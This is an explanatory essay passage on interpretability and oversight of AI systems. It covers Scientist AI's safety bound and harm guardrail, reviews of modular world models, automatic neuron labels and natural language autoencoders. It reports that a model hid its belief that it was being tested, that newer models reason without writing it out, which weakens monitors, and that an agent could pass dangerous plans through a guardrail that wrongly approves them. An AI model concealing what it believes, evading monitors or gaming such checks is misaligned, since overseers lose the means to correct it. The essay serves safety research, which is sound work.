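The Collatz problem illustrates how much a restriction can help. It concerns a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. The problem is whether repeating this rule leads to 1 from every starting number. Computers have confirmed that it does for every starting number up to 2⁷¹. A program that repeats the rule until it reaches 1 will therefore always finish if it accepts only starting numbers below 2⁶⁴ and has room for the larger numbers that occur on the way. This check does not prove that the program would always finish if it accepted any positive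 whole number.

Restrictions may also make a system less capable. Participants in the 2025 discussion pointed out that hand-written rules have done worse than large collections of learned numbers on nearly every test of intelligence. One participant replied that people could still agree to use the weaker method if it was much less dangerous.

The safety argument for Scientist AI relies on restricting the training process, and doesn't require anyone to read the model. It ends in a bound:

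P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of randomly initialised Predictors that is dangerous at any given level of training error, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because their training process never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. They argue that R is small too, but they haven't measured either. The bound covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors, so it leaves out honest mistakes and misuse.

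### A thousand variables in fifty modules

Large designed programs stay manageable mainly because they consist of modules that interact in only a few ways. Suppose a world model has 1,000 true-or-false variables in 50 modules of 20, and the modules form a chain in which each passes one variable to the next.

The full joint table would need about 10³⁰¹ numbers. Separate tables for the 50 modules, each with one set of probabilities for each value of the incoming variable, need about 104 million numbers, which would take 3.3 years to read at one per second. If every variable also has at most three parents, 8,000 numbers are enough, and reading them at the same rate would take a little over two hours. Exact inference is easy for a computer because the treewidth is at most 20, so the largest table has about a million entries.

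Fifty reviewers could each take one module, check what its variables refer to, compare its tables with data or expert opinion, and calculate how its output responds to its input. Two numbers describe that response completely, one for each value of the input, as in the chain from frost to power failure. Two are enough because each module passes on only one binary variable. If the modules passed on k binary variables, the input would have 2ᵏ combinations of values, and describing the output would take 2ᵏ − 1 numbers for each combination.

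| Variables passed from module to module | Numbers needed to summarize one module |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 992 |
| 10 | 1,047,552 |

Some results for single modules apply directly to the whole model. Suppose reviewers show that each of the 50 modules fails with probability at most 1 in 10,000, whatever its input. The probability that at least one module fails is then at most 0.5%, and the probability that two particular modules both fail is at most 1 in 100 million. If the reviewers had measured only average failure rates, the 0.5% limit would still hold, but the 1 in 100 million limit might not. All 50 modules could fail together 1 time in 10,000, because a failure in the first might make the rest fail.

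Effects over long distances are harder to check in this way. Suppose that in every module, changing the input from false to true raises the probability of a true output by 0.98. Over 49 modules, the effect is 0.98⁴⁹, or 0.37. If each reviewer's figure could be wrong by 0.01 either way, the effect could be from 0.22 to 0.61. Independent errors would largely cancel, but reviewers who used the same method might all be wrong in the same direction.

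Modules connected by a narrow interface can still all interact. Suppose each of 50 modules contains one switch and passes on whether the number of raised switches so far is odd. If the last module sets its switch to make the total even, a parity rule links all 50 switches. Even if each reviewer described one module correctly, the rule would appear only when somebody combined the descriptions. Combining them is easy here because the modules are nearly identical, but if each module had a different rule, the combined result could have no short description.

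The arrangement of the modules matters as much as the width of each connection. If every module has one variable that all later modules can depend on directly, these 50 shared variables can depend on one another in any way, and describing their joint distribution could take 1.1 quadrillion numbers. A model of everyday life would probably need many shared variables, such as the price of fuel, which affects farming, travel and heating. Sparsity (having few direct connections) doesn't guarantee that a model can be understood either, since the large grids described earlier were sparse but had a high treewidth.

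Reviewers would also have to check that the real world is as modular as the model. Of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 variables, 490,000 consist of variables from different modules. A reviewer who looks at data for a single module would see none of those pairs.

### Automatic labels for neural networks

Researchers can now partly test Byrnes's doubts about labels, because they have begun to label the parts of neural networks automatically. In 2023, a project that Nick Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata reports much better results with newer models and tools.

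The essay gives preliminary estimates for neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. A pole is roughly one of the two directions in which a neuron can respond. About 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the exact figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many of the weak responses to include.

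One neuron, for example, responds to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The labelling tool listed some of the neuron's responses as unrelated, but many of them turned out to predict that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. The label "Titanic" was right, but it left out part of what the neuron does.

These results weaken the objection that nobody could supply enough labels. They don't settle whether the intuitions of an exceptional mathematician have names. A small unlabelled remainder can also still matter. If 3% of poles are not understood, a calculation that uses 30 poles chosen at random has a 60% chance of including at least one that isn't understood. The poles in a real calculation are not random, so the actual chance could be higher or lower.

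Other findings from Goodfire suggest that the networks also rely on only a small share of their neuron activations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, and that automatically generated descriptions could predict how neurons behave. According to the post, an original purpose of interpretability research was to anticipate problems in situations that nobody had tested. A description that predicts a neuron's behaviour on familiar text is only indirect evidence about such situations.

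Many researchers had earlier worked with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a model's activity as a long list of features, with only a few active at once. These features were often easier to name than neurons, but the translation lost a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a language model with one of the best available autoencoders inserted usually predicted only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

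A newer method describes a model's internal state in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two copies of the language model under study:

1. The first copy receives the list of numbers that encodes the model's state at one point, and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
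3. Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction more accurate.

The descriptions became more informative during training. For example, they showed that a model had inferred a user's occupation from the conversation. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they also showed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with independent methods.

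Such checks are necessary because explanations can look convincing even when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to predict the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations for neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

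Better labels have not yet led to a full account of any large language model. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety within about 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going well. Anthropic already uses these translations in monitoring, but they are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

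Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. Both decisions fit the view that naming the parts and understanding their joint behaviour are separate tasks. They are only limited evidence for that view, because urgent safety problems would have been a reason to change priorities even if it were false.

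### What overseers need to ask

People who oversee an AI system want to know things like whether a proposed action would cause serious harm, whether the system thinks it is being tested, or why it broke a rule. Lindsey notes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted and on which circumstances influenced it. Each of these questions concerns one case and a small number of variables, so overseers rarely need the system's whole joint distribution.

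Scientist AI's guardrail, which decides whether to release an answer, uses queries of this kind. It compares the odds of a specified harm if the system answers with the odds if it does not. Suppose the probability of harm is 1% with the answer and 0.1% without it. The odds are then about ten times as high with the answer, a difference of 2.3 in natural logarithms, so a guardrail with a threshold of 2 would withhold it. This works without anyone understanding the rest of the model, provided the two probabilities are roughly right.

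Bengio and colleagues call their standard for this epistemic caution. They take the correct answer to be the probability that follows from the starting assumptions and the data. In one version of the standard, the Predictor fails if it gives more than 95% when the correct answer is below 90%, or less than 5% when the correct answer is above 10%. They prove that if the Predictor's answers converge to the correct ones, the share of such failures shrinks towards zero as training continues, though some can remain at any finite stage.

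How much the remaining failures matter depends on who asks the questions. If one question in 10,000 produces a failure, someone who asks ten questions a day will see a failure about every three years. An AI agent that checks a million plans against the guardrail will get about a hundred failures. If the agent keeps only the plans that pass, it will keep dangerous plans that the guardrail wrongly passes. Bengio and colleagues leave the problem of questions designed to mislead the Predictor to future work.

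Overseers also need to know which questions to ask. A guardrail that estimates only the risk of a power failure will not detect the risk of a flood. A broad summary of the distribution could help by revealing dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. Labels are a more basic requirement, because without them nobody could ask the model about floods at all.

Some participants in the 2025 discussion would accept an unreadable world model if they could read the system's goals. Others replied that a strange world model can make a system with a harmless goal behave dangerously. For example, a system that wants to make paperclips might believe it lives in a simulation, and that the simulators will make real paperclips if it does something terrible. Goals also have to refer to things in the world model. An instruction to avoid causing pain is useful only if some variable represents pain, and the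 theorem about natural latents does not guarantee that one does.

Reading what a system writes is becoming a weaker substitute for looking inside it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Overseers can test the answers to a few important questions without understanding the whole model. They can ask the same question in different words or another language, and check that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1. Bengio and colleagues suggest tests like these to check whether a system understands its own labels. A system that gave the same wrong answer in every wording would pass, so overseers also need cases in which they can find out what happened, and they will have very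 few of these for catastrophic harms.
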